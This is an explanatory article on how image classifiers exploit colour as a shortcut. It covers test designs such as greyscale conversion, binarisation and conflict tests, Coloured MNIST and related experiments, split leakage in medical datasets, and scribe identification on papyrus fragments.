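# Colour shortcuts in image-based prediction and the tests that remove colour to expose them

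## How colour can stand in for the signal a model is meant to learn

An image model uses a colour shortcut when it gets the right answer from an image's colour instead of from the shape, handwriting or anatomy it was meant to learn. This can happen when colour correlates with the answer in the training images. For example, one scribe's surviving pages may be nearly all in red ink, or a hospital that treats most of the cancers may also produce slightly pinker tissue slides than another hospital. A model that sorts these images by colour can score very well without learning anything about handwriting or tumours. To test for this, researchers remove the colour, keep only the colour, or recolour the images so that colour goes with the wrong answer, then measure how the score changes.

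The intended signal is the property of the image that the makers want the model to use. A colour cue is any colour or brightness information that is correlated with the correct answer in the data but is not the intended signal.

### Images, predictors and held-out tests

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers for red, green and blue. In the common 8-bit format each number runs from 0 to 255, so (0, 0, 0) is black, (255, 255, 255) is white and (200, 40, 40) is a strong red. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual input size for neural networks, is a list of 150,528 numbers. None of these numbers is labelled as ink colour or letter shape. A single pixel is enough to give a colour, but a shape is a pattern across many pixels, which may help explain why networks favour colour. Researchers have examined that question in experiments with deliberately planted colours.

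A predictor is a function from those numbers to an answer, such as the name of a scribe or the probability of a disease. Its makers start with labelled images, for which they already have the answer. Training then adjusts the network's internal parameters in many small steps so that its outputs match the labels more closely. Training optimises only this match, so the network can learn to use any property of the image that improves it.

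Developers test the predictor on labelled images kept out of training, usually chosen at random, and measure its accuracy, which is the share of these images it gets right. This test is good at detecting memorisation, because a network that had only stored its training images would do badly on new ones, but it is poor at detecting reliance on colour.

### Why a random held-out test misses a shared cue

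*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general account of this problem. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the usual test data but fails when a cue unrelated to the intended signal changes. Its toy example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the stars and moons appeared in other positions, because it had learned their positions rather than their shapes.

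A model could tell the stars from the moons in the original pictures by at least three rules: shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three rules also work on any held-out picture from the same source, so testing on more of these pictures can't show which rule the model learned. Varying size at random in the test set would show whether the model counts pixels, and varying position would show whether it relies on position.

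Suppose a collection holds equal numbers of pages by two scribes, and scribe A wrote 95% of his pages in red while scribe B wrote 95% of his in blue. The rule "red means A, blue means B" is right on 95% of the collection. A random split keeps roughly the same proportions in the training and held-out sets, so the rule is also right on about 95% of the held-out pages. If a rule based on real features of the handwriting is right 90% of the time, the colour rule scores higher on the held-out test. On pages where both scribes used both inks equally, the colour rule drops to 50%, while the handwriting rule stays at 90%. Collecting more pages from the same archive would not have helped, and Geirhos and colleagues make the corresponding point about very large image collections, which still contain plenty of opportunities for shortcuts.

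Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, ran this experiment at full scale with a cue that people can hardly see. They took ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and assigned each class one of 22 settings for JPEG compression, the common method of shrinking image files. They recompressed each training photograph either at the setting of its class or at a random one, and varied the probability of using the class setting from one training set to the next. About 45 classes shared each setting, so the compression traces could narrow down the class but not identify it. The stronger the link between setting and class, the higher the models' accuracy on test images recompressed by the same scheme. On the original test images, weak links caused no noticeable drop in accuracy, but strong links caused a drop that grew with the strength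 of the link. Testing only on the recompressed images would therefore have made the models appear to improve.

Their result also shows that inspecting the images carefully is not enough to guard against colour shortcuts. A colour cue can be as obvious as red against blue, but it can also be a slight cast from a scanner lamp that nobody would think to mention.

### Leakage and split leakage

Leakage is closely related to the shortcut. It is information in the test that reveals the answer but would not be available, or would not count, in real use. The idea comes from data mining, where *Leakage in data mining* (2012) described it as introducing information about the target that should not be legitimately available. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, treat it as a false relationship between inputs and answer that comes from how researchers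 collected, sampled or processed their data, and that usually makes the model look better than it is. The journal version of their survey, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), lists 17 scientific fields in which reviewers had found leakage, affecting 294 papers.

A shortcut is a property of the rule a model learned, whereas leakage is a property of the data. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Cows in photographs mostly stand on grass, so a model that detects grass instead of cows relies on a shortcut and will fail on a cow at the beach. The grass is hardly leakage, though, since most real photographs of cows also contain it. Conversely, a test set can leak the answer to a model that doesn't use it.

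Whether a colour cue counts as leakage depends on what the model is for. Kapoor and Narayanan hold that only knowledge of the subject can settle which features are legitimate. Their example is a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. Ink colour is a less clear-cut case. It is useful evidence for an archivist reuniting the torn pieces of one sheet, but a palaeographer trying to recognise the same hand in documents written years apart can't rely on it, because the scribe may have mixed a new batch or bought a different ink.

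Split leakage is a narrower problem that recurs throughout work on manuscripts and medical images. It arises when images from the same page, person or slide fall on both sides of a comparison, such as the training and test sets. Fragments of one page share ink, a writing surface and usually photographic lighting, and cells from one blood smear share a stain. Colour therefore makes it easy for a model to match a test image to training images from the same source and copy their label.

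When a dataset has many images per person, a random split almost always puts images of the same person in both the training and test sets. One widely used set of brain scans has 3,064 slices from only 233 patients, about 13 each. If a researcher puts a random fifth of the slices in the test set, a test slice with just three other slices from the same patient has less than a 1% chance (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) that all three are also in the test set. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) checked a popular redistributed collection that includes some of these scans. Of the 201 test images that its matching method could trace to a patient, 192 had another slice of the same patient in the training set.

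Li and Oluwadare (2026), in *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, measured how much higher scores were when the same patients could appear in both training and testing. They trained four network designs to identify the type of tumour, once with each patient's slices kept together and once with slices assigned individually, and they matched the number of images and the mix of tumour types. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three tumour types, was between 0.032 and 0.046 higher when slices were assigned individually. For one network it rose from 0.939 to 0.982, so the error rate fell by more than two-thirds. They note that the two ways of splitting also put different images into training and testing, so the gap does not isolate the effect of patients being recognisable.

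Those scans are already grey, so removing colour would not have changed them. In colour images, stain is an obvious possible shortcut. In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models*, Albzour (2026) used 10,661 images of single blood cells from 73 people, some with leukaemia. Splitting the images at random rather than by person raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that a randomly chosen cancerous cell gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one) by about 0.04. Albzour lists person-specific staining, imaging differences and differences in the cells themselves as things a model could exploit, but the experiment does not separate them. In digital pathology, where researchers cut each large slide into many small tiles, *AI slipping on tiles* (2019) found inflated scores whenever tiles from one subject were on both sides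 of the split. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later test suite for prostate cancer models, reports that the inflation in the 2019 study reached 41%.

Keeping everything from one page, person or slide on the same side of the split prevents split leakage, but it doesn't remove a colour cue that runs across pages. If all of scribe A's pages are in red ink, a split by page still leaves red ink in both training and testing, and a model that relies on colour scores as well as before. An evaluation has to deal with the two problems separately.

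### What greyscale and black-and-white conversion remove

The gentlest way to take out colour is to convert the image to greyscale, which replaces the three numbers of each pixel by one. The usual formula, as in OpenCV's *Color conversions*, the documentation of a widely used open-source image library, is

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

where Y is the grey level. The weights add up to 1, so white stays at 255 and black at 0, and green counts for the most because the human eye is most sensitive to it. A network that expects three channels can still take such an image, with Y copied into all three.

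Binarising goes further and turns every pixel into pure black or pure white. Shafait, Keysers and Breuel (2008), in *Efficient Implementation of Local Adaptive Thresholding Techniques Using Integral Images*, write the rule for a threshold t as

output = 0 (black) if Y ≤ t, and 255 (white) otherwise.

Handwriting researchers routinely binarize their images, turning every pixel black or white. Akt, Peer and Kleber (2025) explain in *Assessing the impact of Binarization for Writer Identification in Greek Papyrus* that this is meant to leave only the writing, so that the model does not learn the background.

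How far each conversion succeeds depends on the colours. Take three inks on cream paper and a threshold of 128:

| Material | Red, green, blue | Grey level | After binarising at t = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ink | 200, 40, 40 | 88 | black |
| Blue ink | 40, 40, 200 | 58 | black |
| Faded brown ink | 170, 125, 90 | 134 | white |
| Cream paper | 230, 220, 195 | 220 | white |

For the red ink the sum is 59.8 + 23.5 + 4.6, or about 88, and for the blue ink it is 58. A greyscale image has no red or blue in it, but the inks are still 30 grey levels apart, and a network can use that difference as easily as it used the hue. This difference is a residual colour cue, a trace of the original cue that survives the attempt to remove it. A green ink of (40, 121, 40) also comes to about 88, so greyscale would make it indistinguishable from the red. Whether converting images to greyscale removes the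 cue therefore depends on the particular colours, and somebody has to check them.

Binarising at 128 turns both the red and the blue ink black, which removes the colour cue inside the strokes but may leave some of it at the edges. A pixel on the edge of a stroke blends ink and paper. If it is 65% ink, its grey level is about 134 for red ink and 115 for blue, so it turns white beside a red stroke and black beside a blue one. This makes the blue writing slightly thicker than the red.

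Faded brown ink, at 134, falls on the same side of the threshold as the paper and turns white, so its strokes vanish. On a real page the ink would be uneven, and the darker parts of the letters would survive as broken pieces. In both cases, the difference in colour becomes a difference in shape. A network given only black-and-white images could still identify the scribe who used the faded ink from the gaps, and it would also have lost part of that scribe's handwriting.

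Much therefore depends on where the threshold comes from. A global method picks one threshold for the whole page. The best known, Otsu's, chooses the value that makes the grey levels within each of the two resulting groups as uniform as possible. A local method computes a separate threshold for every pixel from its surroundings. Sauvola's, as Shafait and colleagues set it out, is

t = m × [1 + k(s/128 − 1)]

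where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the grey levels in a small window around the pixel, and k is a constant between 0.2 and 0.5. Learned binarisation hands the job to a neural network trained on pairs of page images and correct black-and-white versions.

On a clean page with only the brown ink, Otsu's method would put its threshold somewhere between 134 and 220, and the writing would survive. Real pages have shadows and stains, and one threshold cannot suit both a dark margin and a bright centre. Sauvola's method works better on uneven pages, but its result depends on a setting, k. In a window where a fifth of the pixels are brown ink and the rest are paper, the mean is about 203 and the standard deviation about 34. With k = 0.2 the threshold is 173 and the stroke correctly turns black. With k = 0.5 it is 129 and the stroke vanishes again. Shafait and colleagues call the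 method not very sensitive to k in general, which may well be true of ordinary documents, but the choice of k would matter for faint ink.

Papyrus is hard for all of these methods because its fibres are visible and its background is discoloured. Akt and colleagues compared them on ten images of papyrus fragments using the F-measure, a score out of 100 that falls both when a method misses ink and when it marks background as ink. Otsu's method scored 23.3, Sauvola's scored 57.3 after a search for a good window size, and the best neural network scored 79.8. Even that network misclassifies many pixels, and there is no reason to expect its mistakes to be spread evenly between dark and pale ink.

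Learned methods need correct answers to train on, and papyri seldom come with any. *Feature Mixing for Writer Retrieval and Identification on Papyri Fragments* (2023) had to check its network on images from another collection, altered to resemble papyrus. Using a network does not remove the need for a threshold either. In *Investigating Cross-Spectral Feature Fusion and Targeted Structural Guidance for Multispectral Document Binarization*, Savinda and Dissanayake (2026) feed a network images of each page at four wavelengths, partly because faded ink is hard to recover from visible light alone. They still finish by comparing each output pixel with one global value, which they tune on separate pages.

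### Four ways to test for a colour cue

The logic of these tests is older than neural networks. Geirhos et al. retell a colleague's story about rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The experimenters eventually found that the rats were smelling the paint. When they controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

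With images, the full input is the picture as collected, with its colour, and the stripped input (some papers call it an ablated input) is the picture after the researchers have removed some information, such as colour. Four designs cover nearly all the experiments:

- In test-only stripping, researchers train a model on full inputs and test the same model on stripped inputs.
- In a retrained comparison, they train and test one model on full inputs, train and test another on stripped inputs, and compare the two scores.
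- For a cue-only baseline, they train and test a model on nothing but the suspected cue, for example the average colour of each image.
- In a conflict test, they take a model trained on full inputs and test it on images in which the cue points to one answer and the intended signal to another.

None of the four designs is specific to colour. Li and Oluwadare used test-only stripping when they trained networks on whole brain scans and tested them on scans with either the tumour or everything around it blanked out. They warn that heavy masking also causes a distribution shift, a difference between training and test images that can lower accuracy whatever cue the model uses. Akt and colleagues trained a new network for each method of binarising, so theirs is a retrained comparison between several kinds of stripped input.

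Geirhos and colleagues recommend the cue-only baseline when they advise trying models that should not be able to do the task. One of their examples is a system that answered questions about a film without receiving the film. Their best-known conflict test is a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but standard networks classify it as an elephant. The equivalent for the two scribes would be a page in A's handwriting and B's blue ink.

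## Digits and shapes with colours planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly how well colour predicts the label in a collection of real images, so some researchers add the colour themselves. They take images in which colour carries no information, paint them so that colour matches the label in a chosen share of cases, and train a network on the result. Because they chose that share, they can calculate the score of a rule that uses only colour and compare it with the network's score.

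### Coloured MNIST

The best-known of these experiments starts from MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a task with two classes and made the labels and colours in three steps:

1. Each image gets a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. With probability 0.25 the label flips. The result is the final label, which the network has to predict.
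3. The digit gets a colour, red for label 1 and green for label 0, that agrees with the final label with a set probability.

Because of the flipping in step 2, someone who reads every digit perfectly still gets only 75% of the labels right. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Most test digits therefore have the colour of the wrong class, which makes this an extreme conflict test.

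If the two training sets count equally, the rule "red means 1, green means 0" is right on 85% of the training images, ten points more than a rule that identifies every digit correctly by shape. Combining colour with shape cannot improve on this accuracy. Colour is right and shape wrong on 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of the images, while shape is right and colour wrong on 0.15 × 0.75 = 11.25%, so when the two disagree, colour is right almost twice as often. The most accurate rule for these images therefore always follows colour. Shape should affect only the network's confidence, since colour is right 94% of the time when shape agrees with it and 65% of the time when it doesn't.

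Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on these images and averaged the results over ten runs. The table's figures for the two fixed rules are calculated, and the figures in the other rows are measured.

| Rule or model | Accuracy with training colours (%) | Accuracy with reversed colours (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour alone | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone, read perfectly | 75 | 75 |
| Ordinary network | 87.4 | 17.1 |
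| Network trained on greyscale digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Network trained by invariant risk minimization | 70.8 | 66.9 |

The ordinary network scores 17.1% once the colours are reversed, far below the 50% of random guessing. This is still higher than the 10% that a pure colour rule would score, so the network uses shape a little. If it reads digits perfectly, it follows shape on about one in nine of the images where shape and colour disagree. Its training score of 87.4% is slightly above 85%, the most any rule could reach on new images coloured the same way, probably because it memorised some of the flipped labels.

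The greyscale row comes from a model retrained without colour, and this kind of comparison can mislead without a conflict test. The greyscale model scores 14 points lower than the colour model on images with the training colours, which makes removing colour look harmful. When the colours are reversed, the greyscale model scores 56 points higher and comes within two points of the ceiling for shape.

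The greyscale digits kept no trace of the added colour. This matters because the usual conversion formula turns pure red into a grey level of 76 and pure green into 150, a difference the network could still have used to tell the colours apart. Arjovsky and colleagues describe their greyscale model as ignoring colour by construction.

Invariant risk minimization largely avoids relying on colour, even though colour is never specified as the shortcut. It looks for a rule whose relation to the label is the same in both training sets. This favours the digit, which predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in each, over colour, which is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. A later critique, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), added a cue-only baseline and a version with the roles swapped, so that colour had the stable relation to the label and the digit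 the unstable one. A greyscale model discards the stable cue in that version, which shows that the images alone can't determine which cue is the shortcut.

### How much depends on the flipped labels

The collapse to 17% depends on step 2. With clean labels, a model that recognised digits perfectly by shape would always be right, so colour could add nothing. *Conditioned Direct Feedback Alignment via Activity and Error Geometry* (2026), a study of alternative training algorithms, includes a version with clean labels in which colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 15% at test. A network trained in the standard way scored 82.8% with the colours reversed and 91.2% on a greyscale test. The network relied mostly on shape, which was the better guide throughout, but its accuracy was still more than eight points lower with misleading colour than with no colour.

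More training data can narrow this kind of gap. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a greyscale model beat an ordinary one by 13 points (82% against 69%) when both were trained on 500 images from a version of Coloured MNIST, and by 3 points (93% against 90%) when they were trained on 2,000. The greyscale model's 93% score means that few of the labels in that version can have been wrong. In the original Coloured MNIST, more data should not stop an ordinary model from relying on colour, because colour predicts the training labels better than shape does.

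The harm also depends on how often colour agrees with the label. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) trained networks at 80%, 90%, 95% and 99% agreement, then measured accuracy on the worst-scoring group of test images. With ordinary training, that accuracy was 30.9% at 80% agreement and between 7.8% and 10.1% at the three higher levels, so most of the harm had already occurred by 90%. Several corrective training methods kept the worst group above 70% accuracy at up to 95% agreement, but at 99% the best of those reported reached only about 45%. At that level, a network has very few training images from which to learn that colour is sometimes wrong.

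### Colour against shape, size and angle on equal terms

In the original Coloured MNIST, relying on colour makes statistical sense, but the clean-label result suggests that this is not the only reason models do it. Testing this properly requires cues that predict the label equally well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) built such a test in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, modelling it on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a psychologist watches which rule a person uses to sort cards.

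The study uses images from DSprites, a collection of simple shapes on a black background, with four colours added. It tests four cues (colour, shape, size and angle), each with three values. In the training set the four cues always change together. For example, every image in class 1 might be a small red square within one range of angles, and every image in class 2 a larger green ellipse within another. Any one cue is then enough for 100% accuracy, and nothing in the training images favours one cue over another. Other properties, such as position, vary at random.

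The network trains on only 3 of the 81 possible combinations of colour, shape, size and angle. It is then tested on all 81, and its answers are scored four times, with a different cue defining the right answer each time. Because the test includes every combination, no network can score 100% on more than one cue. A network that relies only on colour scores 100% when colour defines the right answer and 33.3%, which is chance, when shape, size or angle does.

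Scimeca and colleagues trained three quite different designs, each from ten random starting points: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (which scans the image with small filters) and a vision transformer (which cuts the image into patches and relates them). All three relied on colour, scoring near 100% on it. The fully connected network and the transformer scored at chance on every other cue, while the convolutional network also relied somewhat on size, then shape, then angle. When the researchers removed colour from the cues, the networks relied on size instead.

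They repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, using ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. Networks preferred ethnicity, which the researchers link to skin colour. This is weaker evidence about colour because the preference was milder and the three cues together didn't account for the networks' perfect score on matched images. Some unlabelled cue was probably also involved.

### Why colour is easier to learn

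A network with a million parameters is a point in a space of a million dimensions. Training starts at a random point and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the network's outputs fit the labels. With equalised cues, many points fit the training images perfectly, including networks that use colour and networks that use shape or another cue. Scimeca and colleagues' explanation is that the region of networks that use colour is far larger, so training is much more likely to end up there.

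The researchers can't measure the volume of these regions directly, so they rely on indirect checks. To obtain networks that used a less popular cue, they trained on the full set of combinations with that cue as the label. Then they shifted the parameters by a random amount and trained again for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). Networks that had used colour returned to it even after a large shift, while those that had used shape, size or angle increasingly switched to colour as the shift grew. The researchers also traced a path from a colour network to an angle network along which every network fitted the training images well. The networks on this path used colour almost until the angle end. The loss surface was flatter and wider around the colour networks than around the angle networks.

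They point to complexity to explain why the colour region is so large. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Because this cannot be computed in general, they instead counted the parameters in the smallest network, from one family of convolutional designs, that could learn the labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed |
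|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Size | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Angle | more than 273,000 |

This is the order in which the convolutional network had picked up the cues. Earlier theoretical work supplies the link to volume. If someone chose a network's parameters at random, the probability p(f) of getting a particular function f would obey roughly

p(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) is the complexity of f, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. The bound falls exponentially as complexity rises, so complicated functions have to be rare.

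The argument has some gaps. The formula is an upper bound, so it limits how common complicated functions can be but doesn't guarantee that any particular simple one is common. It also describes parameters drawn at random, which is not how real training sets them. The four cues fall in the predicted order, which is suggestive, and the retraining experiments also support the argument, although they put shape slightly ahead of size. For these images, the basic idea is still hard to doubt. Each object has one flat colour on a black background, so a network can get the colour from the average of all the pixels, but it has to work out the outline before it can get the angle.

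Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) describe the same preference in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* using two properties of a cue, predictivity and availability. Predictivity is the share of examples on which the cue gives the right label, which is 85% for colour in Coloured MNIST. Availability is how easily a network can extract the cue and use it. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) adopts both terms but notes that availability is much harder to define mathematically. Hermann and colleagues tested the distinction on pictures of birds against different backgrounds by comparing networks with a Bayes-optimal classifier, which weighs each cue exactly according to its predictivity. The networks relied on the background more than that classifier did. Scimeca and colleagues made the cues equally predictive, so that only availability differed, and their networks clearly favoured colour.

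*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes a way to measure availability. It uses the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that records, for every pair of images, how much a small training step on one would change the network's output on the other. A network learns patterns fastest when they line up with the matrix's top eigenvectors (the directions in which training has the most effect). The paper treats a shortcut as a cue that lines up with these eigenvectors, so the network learns it early, and its influence remains large after training converges.

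### Reliability early in training

If networks learn easy cues first, it might help to make such a cue unreliable at the start, so that the network learns the objects before the cue becomes useful. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*. Their planted cue is a texture, so the study is indirect evidence about colour. They varied the match probability, the chance that an image has the texture of its own class, and then tested the network on conflict images, which have the texture of another class. They measured how often the network predicted the object's class (conflict accuracy) and how often it predicted the texture's class (texture choice).

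On a simple task with four shapes and four textures, the order of training had a very large effect on conflict accuracy but little effect on ordinary accuracy. A small convolutional network trained normally, with highly predictive textures, had an ordinary accuracy of 89.4% and a conflict accuracy of 5.6%. When training began with random textures, the same design had an ordinary accuracy of 87.7% and a conflict accuracy of 81.2%.

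The benefit was much more fragile on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers laid a texture over the photographs and trained two convolutional networks with various match probabilities, then continued training on images where the texture was a very reliable guide to the class. Each table cell gives conflict accuracy and then texture choice, averaged over both networks and three runs.

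| Early match probability | Before the later training (%) | After 1 epoch of it (%) | After 48 epochs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5 / 6.8 | 4.7 / 82.7 | 0 / 100 |
| 25% | 24.3 / 29.0 | 1.7 / 94.1 | 0 / 100 |
| 50% | 15.4 / 55.8 | 0.6 / 98.1 | 0 / 100 |
| 75% | 8.8 / 74.7 | 0.2 / 99.4 | 0 / 100 |
| 100% | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

A cue's reliability early in training affects what a network relies on, but later training can change that. One epoch with a reliable texture erased most of the advantage, and Park and colleagues conclude that the cue has to stay unreliable throughout training. Even the best of these networks classified fewer than a third of the conflict images correctly, so they had learned little about objects that later training could preserve. A network that was already good at the task might keep its advantage longer.

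Degrading images doesn't stop a classifier from relying on texture if the texture still gives away the class. Park and colleagues tested this by training only a simple classifier on fixed image features from existing networks. With features from one vision transformer, the classifier trained on degraded images had an ordinary accuracy of 89.1% and a conflict accuracy of 3.7%. Another, trained on clear images with a match probability of 50%, had almost the same ordinary accuracy, 89.4%, but a conflict accuracy of 72.5%. Removing colour from the textures didn't help either. In a smaller test with grey textures, conflict accuracy still fell from 81.4% at a match probability of 25% to 2.6% at 100%, because the pattern alone identified the class.

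### A patch, a background and a colour cast

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compares three places where colour can enter an image. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a ten-class relative of MNIST, pasted onto a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the network has to name the item. The planted cue is a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background photograph, or a tint over the whole image. The square imitates the markers that appear in some photographs of skin lesions, and the tint imitates differences between cameras or laboratories. In training, the cue matches the item 50%, 80% or 95% of the time. Each version has 20,000 training images and two test sets of 5,000. One test set keeps the match rate used in training, and the other assigns the cue at random, so it matches 10% of the time.

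As the match rate rose, a convolutional network trained from scratch scored higher on the matched test and lower on the random one. Its score on the random test fell most steeply for the square and the tint.

Dembinsky and colleagues then tested the trained network on images with only the item, on a plain background, and images with only the cue. When the cue was the square, the network did better on the cue alone than on the item alone at every match rate, including 50%, where the square is wrong as often as it is right. When the cue was the background or the tint, the network relied mostly on the item at 50%, on both about equally at 80%, and more on the cue at 95%. Neither kind of image resembles the training images, so distribution shift may have lowered some of these scores, but it can't fully explain them because networks trained without a planted cue did well on the item alone.

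The three cues were also not equally easy to correct for. The most successful method, which gave the network extra training images with everything except the item blanked out, raised accuracy on the random test by up to 4.8 points on average. It worked for the square and for strongly predictive backgrounds. The gains for the tint were smaller and less regular because the tint also covers the clothing, so blanking out the rest of the image doesn't remove it. Methods that pushed the network's explanation maps (pictures of which pixels influenced an answer) towards the item raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, although they made the maps look better, moving up to 14 points more of the highlighted area's weight onto the item.

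Gowda, Jain and colleagues (2026) also found a tint hard to correct. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training*, they gave each CIFAR-10 class its own tint. An ordinary network scored 16.5% on this task, compared with 94.8% on the untinted images. Two ways of using a language model to steer training towards the meaning of the classes raised the score only to 18.2% and 18.5%. The same two methods gained 11 and 15 points on a set of faces in which hair colour was correlated with gender.

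It is less clear whether some network designs resist planted cues better than others, but the type of cue seems to matter more than the type of network. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) planted small white squares whose position indicated the class, as well as changes in brightness in one part of the image. Accuracy was nearly perfect with the squares present but dropped sharply on normal images. Convolutional networks lost the least accuracy and vision transformers the most, and high learning rates made the problem worse. The short paper contradicts itself about which transformers are most affected. According to its abstract, they are those without positional encodings (the part of the input that encodes each patch's position), but according to its results, they are those with them. Park and colleagues found the opposite ranking on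 textured digits, where a small network using attention, the mechanism behind transformers, was more robust than a convolutional one. In the experiments of Scimeca and colleagues, all three designs relied on colour.

### Planted cues and collected ones

Most planted colours are much cleaner cues than those in images collected from archives or hospitals. In Coloured MNIST the cue has two values, and a digit's colour depends on its label and chance, not directly on its shape. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* describes this kind of cue as low-dimensional and strongly shifting, whereas the differences in collected data are subtle and spread over many dimensions. Some methods may work on planted cues of this kind because they are so easy to isolate. Dembinsky and colleagues similarly caution that their own images simplify the way cues mix in real ones. Few experiments plant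 cues as subtle as the compression traces that Stojnić and colleagues added to ImageNet.

Colour in collected images is often hard to separate from the intended signal. Converting faded ink to black and white, for example, can break up its strokes. Colours also rarely reverse completely. A scribe who nearly always wrote in red is unlikely to appear in a new collection writing nearly always in blue, and a score of 17% on reversed colours is a poor guide to the loss to expect when colours only become less reliable.

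The arithmetic is also harder to apply to collected images than the designs are. Arjovsky and colleagues knew that colour alone could give 85% accuracy and shape alone at most 75%, because they had set both numbers. With collected images, a baseline that uses only the cue can estimate the first number, but the best score possible from the intended signal is usually unknown. A greyscale model that scores 73% could therefore be close to that limit or far below it.

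## Identifying scribes from papyrus fragments in colour and in black and white

Papyrologists, who study texts on ancient papyrus, often want to know which fragments the same scribe wrote. Egypt's dry climate preserved a vast number of Greek papyri. *PapyRow*, by Cilia, De Stefano and colleagues, reports that more than 70,000 texts have been published and hundreds of thousands have not. Most papyri reached museums through the antiquities market, where sellers often broke them up because the pieces sold for more. A program that could group fragments by handwriting would help scholars rebuild documents and whole archives.

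Researchers give programs two versions of this task. In writer retrieval, the program ranks every other image in a search set by its similarity to a query image. In writer identification, which some papers call writer classification, the program picks one name from a fixed list of scribes whose writing appeared in its training data.

Papyrus is made from strips of plant stem, so each sheet has visible fibres and an uneven brown colour. Museums have also photographed their papyri with different equipment and lighting, and some images show reflections from the protective glass. Two fragments cut from one photograph share these features, so a network can match them by fibres or shade instead of handwriting.

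### Scoring a ranked list

Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries for which the first image in the ranking is correct, meaning that it is by the same scribe as the query. It ignores everything below first place. Mean average precision (mAP) takes the whole ranking into account. Peer, Sablatnig and Kleber (2025), in *Towards the Influence of Text Quantity on Writer Retrieval*, define the average precision of one query as

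AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

where the sum runs over all ranks k, R is the number of correct images in the search set, P(k) is the share of correct images among the first k, and rel(k) is 1 if the image at rank k is correct and 0 if not. If a query has three correct images and they come at ranks 1, 4 and 10, the three precisions are 1/1, 2/4 and 3/10, and the average precision is 0.6. Averaging over all queries gives the mAP.

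Top-1 accuracy and average precision can differ widely when the search set includes fragments of the query's own papyrus. Suppose a collection has 5,000 fragments, and one scribe wrote ten of the papyri, each cut into 50 fragments. A program that recognised papyri perfectly but could not recognise handwriting would rank the other 49 fragments of the query's papyrus first, so its top-1 accuracy would be 100%. The scribe's remaining 450 fragments would be scattered at random down the list, so the average precision would be only about 22%.

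One would therefore expect a page recogniser to have a high top-1 accuracy and a low mAP, but this pattern doesn't prove that the program is one, because having little text to compare can also produce it. Peer, Sablatnig and Kleber cut pages of modern handwriting into single lines and searched for lines by the same person. For one of their networks, top-1 accuracy fell only from 98.9% on whole pages to 94.2% on lines, while mAP fell from 97.0% to 68.6%. They had binarised the pages beforehand, so papyrus fibres and brown backgrounds did not cause the drop.

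### PapyRow

The main experiment on this question uses PapyRow, a dataset that Cilia and colleagues built from the earlier GRK-Papyri. GRK-Papyri has 50 images of writing by ten notaries from the sixth and early seventh centuries, nearly all from the archive of Dioscorus of Aphrodito. The notaries signed their documents, so the labels don't depend on anyone's judgement of the handwriting. Cilia and colleagues extended the set to 122 images and 23 scribes, filled the holes in each papyrus with the colour of its surface, and cut the lines of text into 6,498 fragments, about 53 per image.

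In *Feature Mixing for Writer Retrieval and Identification on Papyri Fragments*, Marco Peer and Robert Sablatnig compare three versions of these fragments, retraining on each: unbinarised, binarised with Sauvola's local thresholds, and binarised with a neural network. They used the scribes' names as training labels in every case.

For retrieval, Peer and Sablatnig divided the scribes into four groups, trained one network on each group, and tested it on fragments from the other three, so no network was tested on a scribe it had trained on. They averaged the results of the four networks. Each test fragment served once as the query and was compared with all the other test fragments, including those from its own page. They scored each ranking twice, once counting fragments by the same scribe as correct and once counting only fragments from the same page.

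For identification, they split each scribe's pages into roughly 30% for training, 20% for validation (checks during training) and 50% for testing. They kept each page within a single set because they expected similar backgrounds to bias the result, particularly in colour images.

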